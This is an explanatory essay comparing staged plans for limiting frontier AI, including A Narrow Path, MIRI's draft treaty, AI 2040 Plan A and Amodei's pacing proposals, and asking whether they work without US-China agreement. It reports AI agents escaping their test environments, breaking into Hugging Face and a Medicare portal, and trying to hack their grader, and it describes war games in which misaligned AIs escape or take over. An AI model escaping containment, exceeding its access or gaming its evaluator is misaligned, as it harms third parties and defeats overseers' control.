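# Can staged plans for governing advanced AI work without agreement between the great powers?

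## What staged plans propose and why their feasibility is disputed

A staged plan for governing advanced AI puts its measures in order so that some can begin before governments agree on the rest. Such plans typically start with rules inside one country and end with international limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at the time. The main worry behind these plans is superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The later steps need the United States and China to agree, and critics doubt that they will.

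### Why limit frontier AI, and why through compute

Engineers train modern AI models on enormous amounts of data rather than writing them line by line, and they understand the resulting systems poorly. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, that people understand maybe three percent of what happens inside a model. Developers know from experience that more computing power yields a more capable model. But they cannot predict at what point a model will match a human at programming or persuasion, as Miotti explained in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*.

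The fear is that people will build AI smarter than themselves before they know how to control it, and that humanity will not survive. Lennart Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, lists other dangers that governments might want to reduce: military AI that upsets deterrence, engineered pandemics, and mass unemployment. Limits also delay any good the technology would do, so most proposals include an eventual end to them. People still disagree about how large the danger is, and those who think it is small have little reason to accept the delay.

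Most of these proposals would govern AI through compute, the computing power used to train or run it. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* measures a training run's compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The research institute Epoch AI estimates about 2×10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and, more speculatively, 5×10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). One plan proposes a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, about twice the Grok 4 estimate.

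Compute appeals to regulators because it is physical. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, largely to designs by the American firm Nvidia. The data centres that house the chips draw as much power as small cities, and satellites can photograph them. But compute is only a proxy for capability. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute, yet it scored well above GPT-4 on Epoch's capability index. Finke points out that a fixed ceiling on compute would slow progress without stopping it, since better data and algorithms would keep improving models trained below the ceiling.

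### Why the United States and China matter most

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs data to calculate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is still rising, and 何 (2026) reports from the same data in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that it reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the chips but far less of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips.

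The American lead over China looks larger when compute is counted by owner instead of location. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies held over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and all Chinese companies together held just over 5%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and the compute that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggling through 2025 brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a third of its total. Google alone owns the equivalent of about five million. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

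In finished models China is much closer. Every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Finke assumes that this gap persists. Newer figures scatter around it:

| Source | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caixin Global (2026), on Stanford's AI Index | April 2026 | Top American and Chinese models | 2.7% in performance |
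| Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* | November 2026 | Chinese models and their competitors | Possibly up to nine months |
| Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* | December 2026 | China's Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best proprietary models | 93 days |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | Undated | China's GLM-5.3 and the best closed models, on cyber skills | Six to seven months |

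The measured American lead over China depends heavily on the test. In October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis revised its index to include more real software engineering, scientific work and unpublished questions. On the revised index, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth in the world to twelfth, with 47 points against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (祁, 2026, *美国大模型为何再度领先？*). A lead of three to nine months seems a fair estimate for late 2026, probably nearer nine for hard practical work. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, and Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026, so the real lead may at times be longer.

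### A worked example: *A Narrow Path*

ControlAI, a non-profit that Miotti founded, published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. The plan has three phases, numbered from zero.

Phase 0, "Safety", consists of laws and institutions that countries should adopt at once to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. ControlAI would ban AIs that can escape the environment their operators run them in, as well as AIs that improve other AIs. Developers would need a licence to train any model above a certain size. They would also have to keep each model's abilities within known bounds and make a case for its safety before release. National regulators could halt a training run, revoke a licence, prosecute individuals or, in extreme cases, dissolve a company. Cloud providers would have to know who their customers are and be able to shut a model down.

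The ban on AI that improves AI has become harder for leading AI companies to accept since 2024. ControlAI tried to keep the ban narrow by applying it only to systems produced by mathematical optimisation, which exempts software written by people but covers every large language model. 祁 suspects that using AI to build its successors is a main reason American models have pulled ahead again. If so, the ban now covers the practice these companies would least like to give up.

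In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti called the 20-year figure a "forcing function" because planners have to check whether a given set of measures would really hold that long. It also allows for the slowness of governments, which would have to build new institutions while scientists built a new field. ControlAI expected superintelligence within three to 15 years, so the ban would have to last longer than 15 years. Other AI development would continue, and Miotti expected it to automate most labour even with the ban in place.

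Phase 1, "Stability", adds international institutions. National bans might collapse under rivalry between states, or a rogue developer might evade them, so ControlAI proposes a treaty, an international oversight system and a joint research project, GUARD, with enough benefit for every member to make staying in worthwhile. Phase 2, "Flourishing", would begin once that system is stable. Scientists would develop a way to measure intelligence, as earlier scientists did for temperature, and engineers would learn to build AI that is safe by design. The goal is AI powerful enough to transform the economy that remains a tool under human control and short of superintelligence.

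ControlAI has since turned the plan into a campaign. Under *The Direct Institutional Plan*, it is taking the plan to legislators country by country, with draft bills for the United Kingdom and the United States. In June 2026 Miotti argued that the United States should ban superintelligence at home, adopt a policy of preventing it everywhere, and then work with other countries on a "trust but verify" agreement. Members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone outside the agreement who tried to build it. Miotti concedes that such an agreement is "a tall order" but thinks that waiting makes it harder, because within a few years better algorithms and smaller chips could let projects too small to monitor build superintelligence.

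### The objection

The case against the plan draws on ControlAI's premise that superintelligence is deadly wherever it appears. If so, a ban protects people only if it holds in every country able to build superintelligence. Miotti accepts this, and said in the interview that the problem is "not even a single country issue to solve".

But the agreement needed to sustain the ban looks unlikely. The United States would have to give up a lead in what may be the most valuable technology of the century, and China would have to freeze its own programme while it is behind. Both would also have to let outsiders inspect facilities that matter to their security, and believe that the other had no covert project.

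Without that agreement, an American ban binds only Americans. A Chinese developer a few months behind keeps working, catches up within a year and then moves ahead. Superintelligence still gets built, somewhat later and in China. Meanwhile, the United States has lost a lead that it could have used for safety work or to bargain for Chinese concessions. On this reasoning, the early stage is worthless if the rival is close behind, and harmful if the rival is also less careful.

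### Three tests for a stage

This is a serious argument, but it treats each stage as a single block that a country adopts whole and for good. Three questions help to take the blocks apart:

- Whose consent does the measure need: one government's, a few allies', or that of Washington and Beijing together?
- Does it do any good if the next stage never comes?
- Can a government reverse it, and what will it have lost by then?

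The objection applies more to some Phase 0 measures than to others. It hardly applies to customer checks at cloud providers, shutdown mechanisms and safety cases before release, which one government can adopt alone and a legislature can repeal. These measures are useful even if no other country adopts them, because American companies make the frontier models and an accident at one of those companies could hurt Americans first.

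A ceiling on training, or a ban on superintelligence, is harder to defend if only one country adopts it. One government can enact Phase 0, but the 20-year aim requires the same law in every country that could build superintelligence. The plan also calls for regulators with some independence from politics, which would be hard to establish in China's one-party system. If no other country follows, an American ceiling would delay superintelligence by roughly the lead American models have over Chinese ones. The delay might be longer, because Chinese developers have relied partly on distillation, training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones, and would have no newer American models to learn from.

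Reversing such a ceiling is legally simple. Keep the Future Human, another staged plan, proposes that the American government ask companies to stop training runs above 10^27 FLOP and tell other countries that it may lift the pause if they refuse to take similar steps. Training can resume quickly if the data centres are ready, but the delay is longer if construction stopped too. Finke cites construction times of about four months for the fastest frontier data centre so far and 12 months for the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale. Lifting the pause would not restore the lead lost in the meantime. However the pause is drafted, Washington's freedom to drop it at will makes it safer for Washington but less convincing to Beijing as a 20-year promise.

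Phase 1 can do what ControlAI wants only if both powers consent. A smaller group of states would still have some value, because the United States and its partners control most of the chip supply chain and could track chips and withhold them from outsiders. That would be closer to denying a rival the means of building frontier AI than to reaching an agreement with it. A state that leaves a treaty, usually after a period of notice, cannot take back what inspectors saw or what a joint project taught the other members.

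Phase 2 is the phase whose work could start immediately, because research on measuring intelligence and on safer design needs nobody's permission and would help with or without a treaty. Nobody can withdraw the knowledge once it is public, but few would want to. Using that knowledge to build transformative AI would still require the ban on superintelligence to hold, since a safe method in one laboratory does not oblige a competitor to use it. It would also be harder to reverse, because an economy that had come to depend on such systems could not easily give them up.

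The objection is therefore strong against the 20-year aim but weak against many of the measures meant to achieve it. The difficult case is a national limit on frontier training that no rival has matched.

### Three positions

Some hold that an agreement between the United States and China is necessary and attainable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, depends on a coalition led jointly by the two countries. Others think that one government can begin alone, with steps that serve its own interests and leave room for others to join, as in Amodei's three-step proposal. A third group wants the leading state to keep its lead, mainly by denying rivals the means to catch up, and thinks that accepting limits without a matching promise from rivals would help those rivals.

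## The case that an agreement between the United States and China is needed

People who think a great-power agreement is necessary, meaning a deal that limits AI development and binds at least the United States and China, argue roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence built anywhere endangers people everywhere.
2. If one state stops alone, a rival can overtake it.
3. The United States and China hold most of the means to build superintelligence.
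4. So those two must agree, and together they can bring in everyone else.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make the fullest case for an agreement between the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), which includes a complete draft treaty.

The case rests mainly on the claim that superintelligence is dangerous wherever it appears. Engineers train models instead of writing them, so nobody can give a model a particular goal by hand. Scher and colleagues infer that a system much smarter than people could pursue aims nobody chose, and could kill everyone deliberately or as a side effect. They contrast this with nuclear weapons, which India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, an outcome the world has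 lived with. They compare a single superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange, so an AI treaty that let as many countries build one would have failed.

The case for an agreement rests on a probability of about 10% that superintelligence would kill everyone, not on proof that it would. Regulators of nuclear plants reject risks hundreds of times smaller. In a 2023 survey cited in support, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task. That is a large share, but most respondents put the risk lower, and nobody has a way to measure it.

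Someone who expects engineers to keep control of advanced AI can still accept a version of the claim that an agreement is needed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the non-profit AI Futures Project, makes this case in a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He argues that if the United States alone had an obedient superintelligence, every other country would be at its mercy, and whoever commanded the system might also end American democracy. Almost everyone therefore has a reason to want limits. Kokotajlo admits that this argument is least persuasive to a president or chief executive who expects to be in command.

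Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Newer comparisons of the two countries' models suggest three to nine months, which fits that estimate well enough. But six months is the time China needs to match existing American models, and nobody knows how far those models are from superintelligence.

China's consent matters because its developers have kept close to the frontier despite the country's small share of the world's AI compute. Other countries could later do the same. Scher and colleagues expect that a deal between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next-closest country caught up.

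Scher and colleagues want nearly every state to join the agreement. Washington and Beijing would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure, and could put sanctions on states that refused. For Taiwan, the home of TSMC, they would copy the arrangement used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues concede that other strong states, such as the permanent members of the UN Security Council, will join only if membership serves their interests. Two years is a short time to persuade them all, but it is a much better starting point than six months.

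The argument also takes for granted that Washington cannot simply keep China from building superintelligence, which is what advocates of denial hope to do.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft comes close to a halt. It limits training runs by the number of operations they use:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed if the developer reports its code and data beforehand, uses only approved techniques, and gets written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
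| Below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without oversight |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

GPT-4 took about 20 times as much compute as this ceiling of 10^24 FLOP allows, and DeepSeek-R1 about four times as much. Another staged plan sets its ceiling a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers could still train specialised systems for medicine or self-driving cars, though large ones would need special permission. But they could not train a better general model by using more compute, which is the usual method.

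Chips are the second target. Within 120 days, governments would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. This limit complements the training thresholds, because 16 H100s running at full theoretical speed take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. A developer with one small private cluster could therefore do little harm, but finding larger hidden clusters is a much harder problem.

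Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. They are "not excited" about this, but think that limits on compute would soon fail without it. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run just small enough to escape monitoring would produce a model as capable as one from the largest run allowed at the start. A single invention can also speed up progress. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

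The same trend has probably made the draft's numbers out of date. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling at a third of the compute DeepSeek-V3 had used, partly to leave room for better algorithms. Algorithms that improve threefold a year use up that margin in one year, and more than a year has passed. A government that wanted the same protection in late 2026 would have to set the ceiling lower.

Two bodies would run the treaty. An Executive Council, which at first has only the United States and China as members, sets policy and makes new decisions by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, supervises training and proposes changes to the limits. Its director-general can change a threshold at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

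If the two powers deadlock, the existing limits stay in force. This is useful when one of them no longer wants the restrictions, but less so when algorithms improve and the limits need to be lowered, because either power can block that change too.

The treaty has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might last decades. They leave open what conditions should allow the limits to be loosened. Their suggestions include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the field that tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend. They also suggest a single, internationally monitored project to build more advanced AI. They acknowledge that the world would give up some of AI's benefits, industry would lose money, inspections might expose secrets, and the United States would surrender its lead.

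### Six stages towards the treaty

Scher and colleagues concede that "there does not yet exist the political will" for any of this. In mid-2025, they thought, neither government worried enough about superintelligence to stop. So they sketch how the two might work up to the full treaty:

1. The two heads of state issue a joint declaration. They rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Both sides start tracking chips and researching methods of verification.
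2. Senior officials set up secure lines of communication. Each government gives the other a confidential yearly account of its most consequential AI systems, covering their purpose, abilities and data centres but leaving out model weights and algorithms. It also gives notice of major training runs.
3. The two governments negotiate limits on training, chips and research, and test whether inspectors can confirm what chips are doing.
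4. The full treaty takes effect, with its ban on large training runs.
5. Members use the halt to work on alignment, as well as on unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.
6. They put the solutions into practice and build superintelligence safely.

Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation, and they attach no dates to it.

The stages make the early steps less demanding, but the same number of governments must consent. Even the opening declaration needs both heads of state. During the first three stages, the two sides mostly exchange information and keep building. In the fourth they have to stop building, and nothing they have done by then obliges them to. Talks and joint tests might build the trust for that step, but Scher and colleagues mainly expect political will to grow as leaders come to understand the danger. If leaders don't come to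 understand it, the process could stay at stage three indefinitely.

A single government could do some useful work before any agreement. Scher and colleagues separately list measures that could begin immediately, such as locating chips, developing controls that work on the chips, and setting up a government team to assess models.

Moving slowly through the stages has its own disadvantage. They believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but, like Miotti, they expect delay to make it harder to enforce, partly because states may have built secret facilities by then.

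### Plan A: slow down until 2040

The AI Futures Project published a more permissive design, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in human extinction or permanent rule by a few. Plan A is also a year-by-year story, but in it the American government makes good decisions. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

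Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes the timetable in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, and the interview with Kokotajlo fills in some dates:

- In 2028 or 2029, after several alarming incidents, an American president proposes joint regulation to China, and China accepts. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* adds that both countries declare their computing facilities and that all new training stops during the negotiations.
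- In the early 2030s, companies train more powerful models in data centres that both governments can audit. A ceiling on capability applies to everyone, and the two governments raise it together.
- In the mid-2030s, development pauses at AI about as able as the best human experts. Guards and other AIs watch these systems closely, while very large numbers of them work on alignment.
- Around 2040, people trust their AIs enough to give them the final say over things like nuclear weapons, though humans still make policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

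In the same scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. The final date is flexible, and Alexander writes that if the AIs of 2040 want until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time.

Plan A forbids an "intelligence explosion", in which AI does the research that produces better AI and progress accelerates out of control. Companies may keep building data centres and training larger models, but the joint regime holds back new algorithms. Kokotajlo argues that a bigger version of a familiar model adds only a little risk, whereas the methods that kept familiar models under control may fail on a new kind. Developers would also have to publish how they train their models. Outsiders could then spot dangerous practices, and companies in other countries could catch up, which Kokotajlo regards as a benefit because it prevents a monopoly.

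Even under this slowdown, 80,000 Hours reports, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by 2036–37. If the deal collapsed, the new computing power would make a renewed race faster than the one the deal had stopped, so each side would be able to destroy data centres built after the deal.

MIRI's draft and Plan A both put Washington and Beijing jointly in charge, but they differ on how to use the time an agreement would buy. Alexander expects any such deal to break down eventually, as arms control treaties have. He reports the team's estimate that about 1.5% of chips would escape detection and that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to become decisive. He concludes that the work has to be done within a decade or two, which Plan A aims to achieve by having expert-level AIs do most of it.

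Scher and colleagues call relying on AI systems to help solve alignment "an irresponsible gamble". Early systems may be too weak to solve it, and stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. Kokotajlo shares some of the worry. He doubts that human researchers alone would solve alignment in ten years, but finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AIs, thinking a hundred times faster than humans, could do it in a few years.

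The choice between MIRI's near-halt and Plan A depends largely on how long a deal would last. If it lasted 50 years, the near-halt looks safer, because nobody would have to build dangerous AIs to help study the danger. But a strict halt that lasted only ten years might end with alignment still unsolved and more efficient chips on the market. Neither team can know how long a deal would last. In the discussion of its announcement, the AI Futures Project called a complete shutdown a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

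They also disagree about publishing research. A critic in that discussion feared that someone would publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, after which limits on large data centres would no longer help. The project replied that secrecy would leave the public less able to judge whether AI is safe, and that it was open to stricter rules if they gained political support. The critic has a point, because although Plan A slows the search for better algorithms, it would spread any that were found.

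The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction" and puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5–20%. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopted it, but he recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

### Would a conditional promise be easier to obtain?

MIRI's draft and Plan A both ask governments to stop training before anyone has shown that a particular model is dangerous. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let development continue until someone shows that a model is dangerous. The non-profit Existential Risk Observatory proposed the treaty in TIME in late 2024, arguing that many people would find an immediate pause politically unpalatable. The group took the idea from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists, who had recommended "if-then commitments" that take effect when an AI system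 shows a specified dangerous ability.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) turned the proposal into a list of provisions in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. National AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would set a compute threshold and examine each model above it at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Auditors would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to ensure that development paused. Even an international research laboratory would not be exempt. The parties would need to include the United States and China.

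Only the pause is conditional. Audits, reports from cloud companies and checks on the movement of chips would begin at once, so governments would face some of the burdens immediately, including letting foreigners inspect sensitive facilities.

Even so, such a promise should be easier to sign. A government that thinks dangerous AI is decades away can accept it and expect never to have to pause. TIME's essay stresses that existing models would be unaffected and that the treaty would permit new general models if developers could show that the risk was low enough. The essay suggests a limit of 0.002% a year, which it describes as the standard for nuclear reactors.

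The difficulty returns when a model nears the limit. The United States leads, so that model would probably be American, and the US government would have to stop an American company while Chinese developers continued towards the limit. A government that refuses to give up its lead now may well refuse then, when the lead would look even more valuable.

It would also have room to dispute the facts. Scholefield and colleagues report that Britain's AI safety institute has said tests cannot certify a system as safe. Danger is also hard to prove, because a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. The institutes belong to governments, and some tests need security clearance, so an American institute might be the only one able to examine an American model fully. Beijing would then have to trust its verdict. As of early 2025, China had no single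 official institute of this kind, although five Chinese bodies shared the work.

MIRI's team has a more basic objection to waiting. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model, so governments may find out only after it exists. They would then have to control how people use the model as well as how developers train new ones, which would require more intrusive inspection.

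The conditional treaty is easier to sign mainly because it postpones the hardest decision, whether to pause. It would still be worth having if audits and inspections were running well before that decision, since two governments that already check each other's data centres can agree on a pause much faster. But it still depends on governments being alarmed. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that a treaty may require the public and policymakers to see risk differently. They want companies to report incidents because people often respond only to harm that has already happened. They also describe researchers who consider any treaty infeasible in the near future and would rather strengthen existing bodies and voluntary standards.

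### Do these plans need unusually wise governments?

Many people find agreements like these unrealistic because they require governments to be far-sighted, cooperative and patient all at once. Alexander concedes part of this, writing that America in Plan A is "wise and foresightful by narrative fiat", while its rivals behave as they plausibly would. A deal struck in 2029 would also have to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036 to last until 2040.

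The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games in which players take the parts of governments, companies and AIs. In roughly ten, the players began with an informal American–Chinese understanding on something like Plan A, and these games went much better on average. But in about two of them, governments restricted compute without making research transparent, and learned little about alignment over several years. A new administration then lifted the restrictions and raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over.

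Kokotajlo's main reply is that crises change what governments will consider. He points to the Trump administration, which rejected AI regulation but later used export controls to stop the deployment of one of Anthropic's Claude models because it feared that users could get round the safeguards. He also notes that the United States and the Soviet Union became allies soon after Hitler invaded the Soviet Union. In some of the war games, the United States and China start out racing but later agree to shut down their data centres.

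The Claude order shows that the US government can act quickly against an American company. The order did not need China's consent, so it is little evidence of whether two rivals could agree. The wartime alliance is closer to what Plan A requires, but it took an invasion to bring it about. When players in the war games choose a shutdown, they usually do so too late, often after an AI has escaped. The games can't be used to estimate how likely a timely agreement is, because most of them begin only months before AI can automate AI research. Kokotajlo's reply depends on a crisis that frightens both governments badly and still leaves them time to act.

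If such a crisis comes, a finished plan could matter a great deal. Alexander cites Milton Friedman's view that political change happens in crises and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. Scher and colleagues give the same reason for drafting a treaty that nobody will sign yet. This is a good reason to write the plans, whatever their chances of being adopted.

Both designs also depend on governments not abusing their new powers, which include detailed knowledge of AI research and a large say over who may do it. In one war game, the players solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, since it may leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. Kokotajlo would guard against abuse by having research published, which would make it harder for a president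 or a company to train secret loyalties into an AI.

The two designs require the powers to act wisely at different times. Under MIRI's draft, they need the most wisdom at the start, when both have to give up frontier training. After that, either can keep the limits in place by refusing to change them, unless the other withdraws. Plan A may be easier to accept because it offers both sides rapid growth, but they would have to keep agreeing on how far to raise the ceiling while their economies doubled every year.

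Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about where to begin. By July 2026 he thought the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

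## The case that one government can begin with its own developers

Kokotajlo's newer plan, to regulate American companies first and invite China afterwards, makes sense only if a government can achieve something useful by regulating only its own developers. It can license them, send in auditors, block a release, cap the compute they use for research or order them to stop training. But it cannot bind a developer in another country, or keep that developer from catching up in the meantime.

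Like safety cases and shutdown mechanisms, audits can help even if no other country adopts them. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists other intrusions, including one into a non-public Medicare portal in Australia, and notes that OpenAI has warned more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. Auditors with a legal right to inspect OpenAI's tests might have caught the problem earlier, and the US government could have sent them without China's agreement.

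A cap on capability research is harder to justify alone, because it only buys time. But Washington could impose such limits quickly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that it could do so today with almost no preparation, though preparation would make the limits cheaper and more effective. Their group, the AI Futures Project, suggests four options:

- **A temporary pause** on making frontier models more capable. The government could, for instance, require companies to spend all their compute on serving customers.
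- **Minimum shares of compute for other uses**, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results of that research, which discourages them from using it to advance capabilities.
- **A limit on which models may do AI research**, perhaps only those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **A ceiling on risk**, such as less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors.

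Lifland and colleagues think the ceiling on risk would be best if a government ran it well. But it is the easiest to abuse or bungle, because it rests on subjective judgements.

### Amodei's three steps

The best-known proposal for starting with domestic developers comes from the head of a company it would restrict. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for "pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

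Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Two developments changed his mind. Since about the summer of 2026, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Then, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months, a similar swarm could be able to take over the entire internet.

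The plan has three steps:

| Step | What it involves | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts get employee-like access to a company, check that it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents | The company's, unless its government makes this compulsory |
| Democratic coordination | Frontier companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress | The companies' and their governments' |
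| Global coordination | Democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, and to verify it | China's above all |

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators at once and has begun working with them. Coordination among companies needs government support because, as Amodei notes, some forms of it are legally difficult. It may need less diplomacy than its name suggests, since American companies make the frontier models and a single American law could achieve most of this coordination. Allies would matter mainly for keeping companies from moving abroad. Global coordination is the only step that requires China's agreement, and Amodei says governments need not take the steps strictly in order.

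Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. But he puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. If China keeps its present speed, American companies cannot slow down by a year or two and stay ahead. So the plan needs China to slow down as well, whether because of an agreement, a lack of chips, or having less to copy.

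### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined what frontier AI legislation should contain:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies assess the dangers each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outsiders they license, test the models. The government can block a release, and also a training run or internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
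3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** After training a significantly more capable model, a company waits before using it to improve future ones. The wait starts at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency can lengthen it.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government blocks models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

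Congress could enact all five measures without consulting another government. They resemble the licensing rules in Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path* but do not ban superintelligence. Risk assessments, audits and evaluators would mostly produce information, and would not slow anyone down until a regulator blocked something. The waiting period would slow every frontier developer automatically, and the capability thresholds would stop those whose safety work had fallen behind. In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh observes that the power to block training, combined with the thresholds, comes close to requiring a licence to train.

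The AI Futures Project supports most of this but would rather cap the compute that companies use for research than rely on capability thresholds. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that nobody can yet assess risk well enough to avoid contested judgements about which models to block. Amodei prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, while a cap only slows it down. That is a real advantage, but a cap seems the better place to start because auditors can already count chips and hours, whereas nobody can yet measure alignment to a standard that would hold up in court.

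None of this amounts to a pause, which Amodei calls "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that he believes people can build AI safely. But he has said that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would also back a pause in frontier development if it came with a verifiable global freeze that included China, and that he warned against delays by the United States alone.

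This is in tension with his own proposals, since a compulsory waiting period in American law would delay only the United States. The two positions are compatible if the delay is short. A country with a lead of six to 12 months can wait 60 to 90 days and still be ahead, but an open-ended pause would use up the lead.

### Would Chinese developers slow down too?

Supporters of starting at home often argue that China would slow down whether or not it agreed to anything. Lifland and colleagues write that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil from, and worse algorithms and models to steal. The argument has three premises:

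1. Much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods.
2. An American slowdown would leave less to copy.
3. Chinese developers could not make up the loss with their own research.

There is some evidence that Chinese developers copy American models, but nobody has measured how much it helps them. *America First*, a newsletter essay that makes this argument, says that Moonshot's Kimi K3 is "definitely borrowing something from US models". But its author admits that the evidence is mostly "a few interesting tweets" and calls the conclusion speculation. The essay suggests measuring how much of each new foreign model's ability derives from public American models. Until someone does, nobody can say whether an American slowdown would reduce China's speed by a tenth or by more than half.

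The second premise depends on what American companies slow down. If they only hold back releases, Chinese developers have fewer new models to distil from, and the companies' lead may even grow because their internal work continues. If they also slow their research, spies have less to steal, but the lead shrinks.

The third premise is the weakest. Chinese laboratories invented several techniques that American ones now use, as *America First* acknowledges. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of industry constraints and partly because of Beijing's priorities. An American slowdown would affect that work less.

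Even if all three premises are true, American models that are already public would remain available. A Chinese developer could keep learning from them until it matched them, and the lack of newer models would slow it only after that. So the copying argument gives a reason to doubt that China would get far ahead of a paused United States, but much less reason to doubt that it would catch up.

### Does slowing down now leave less room later?

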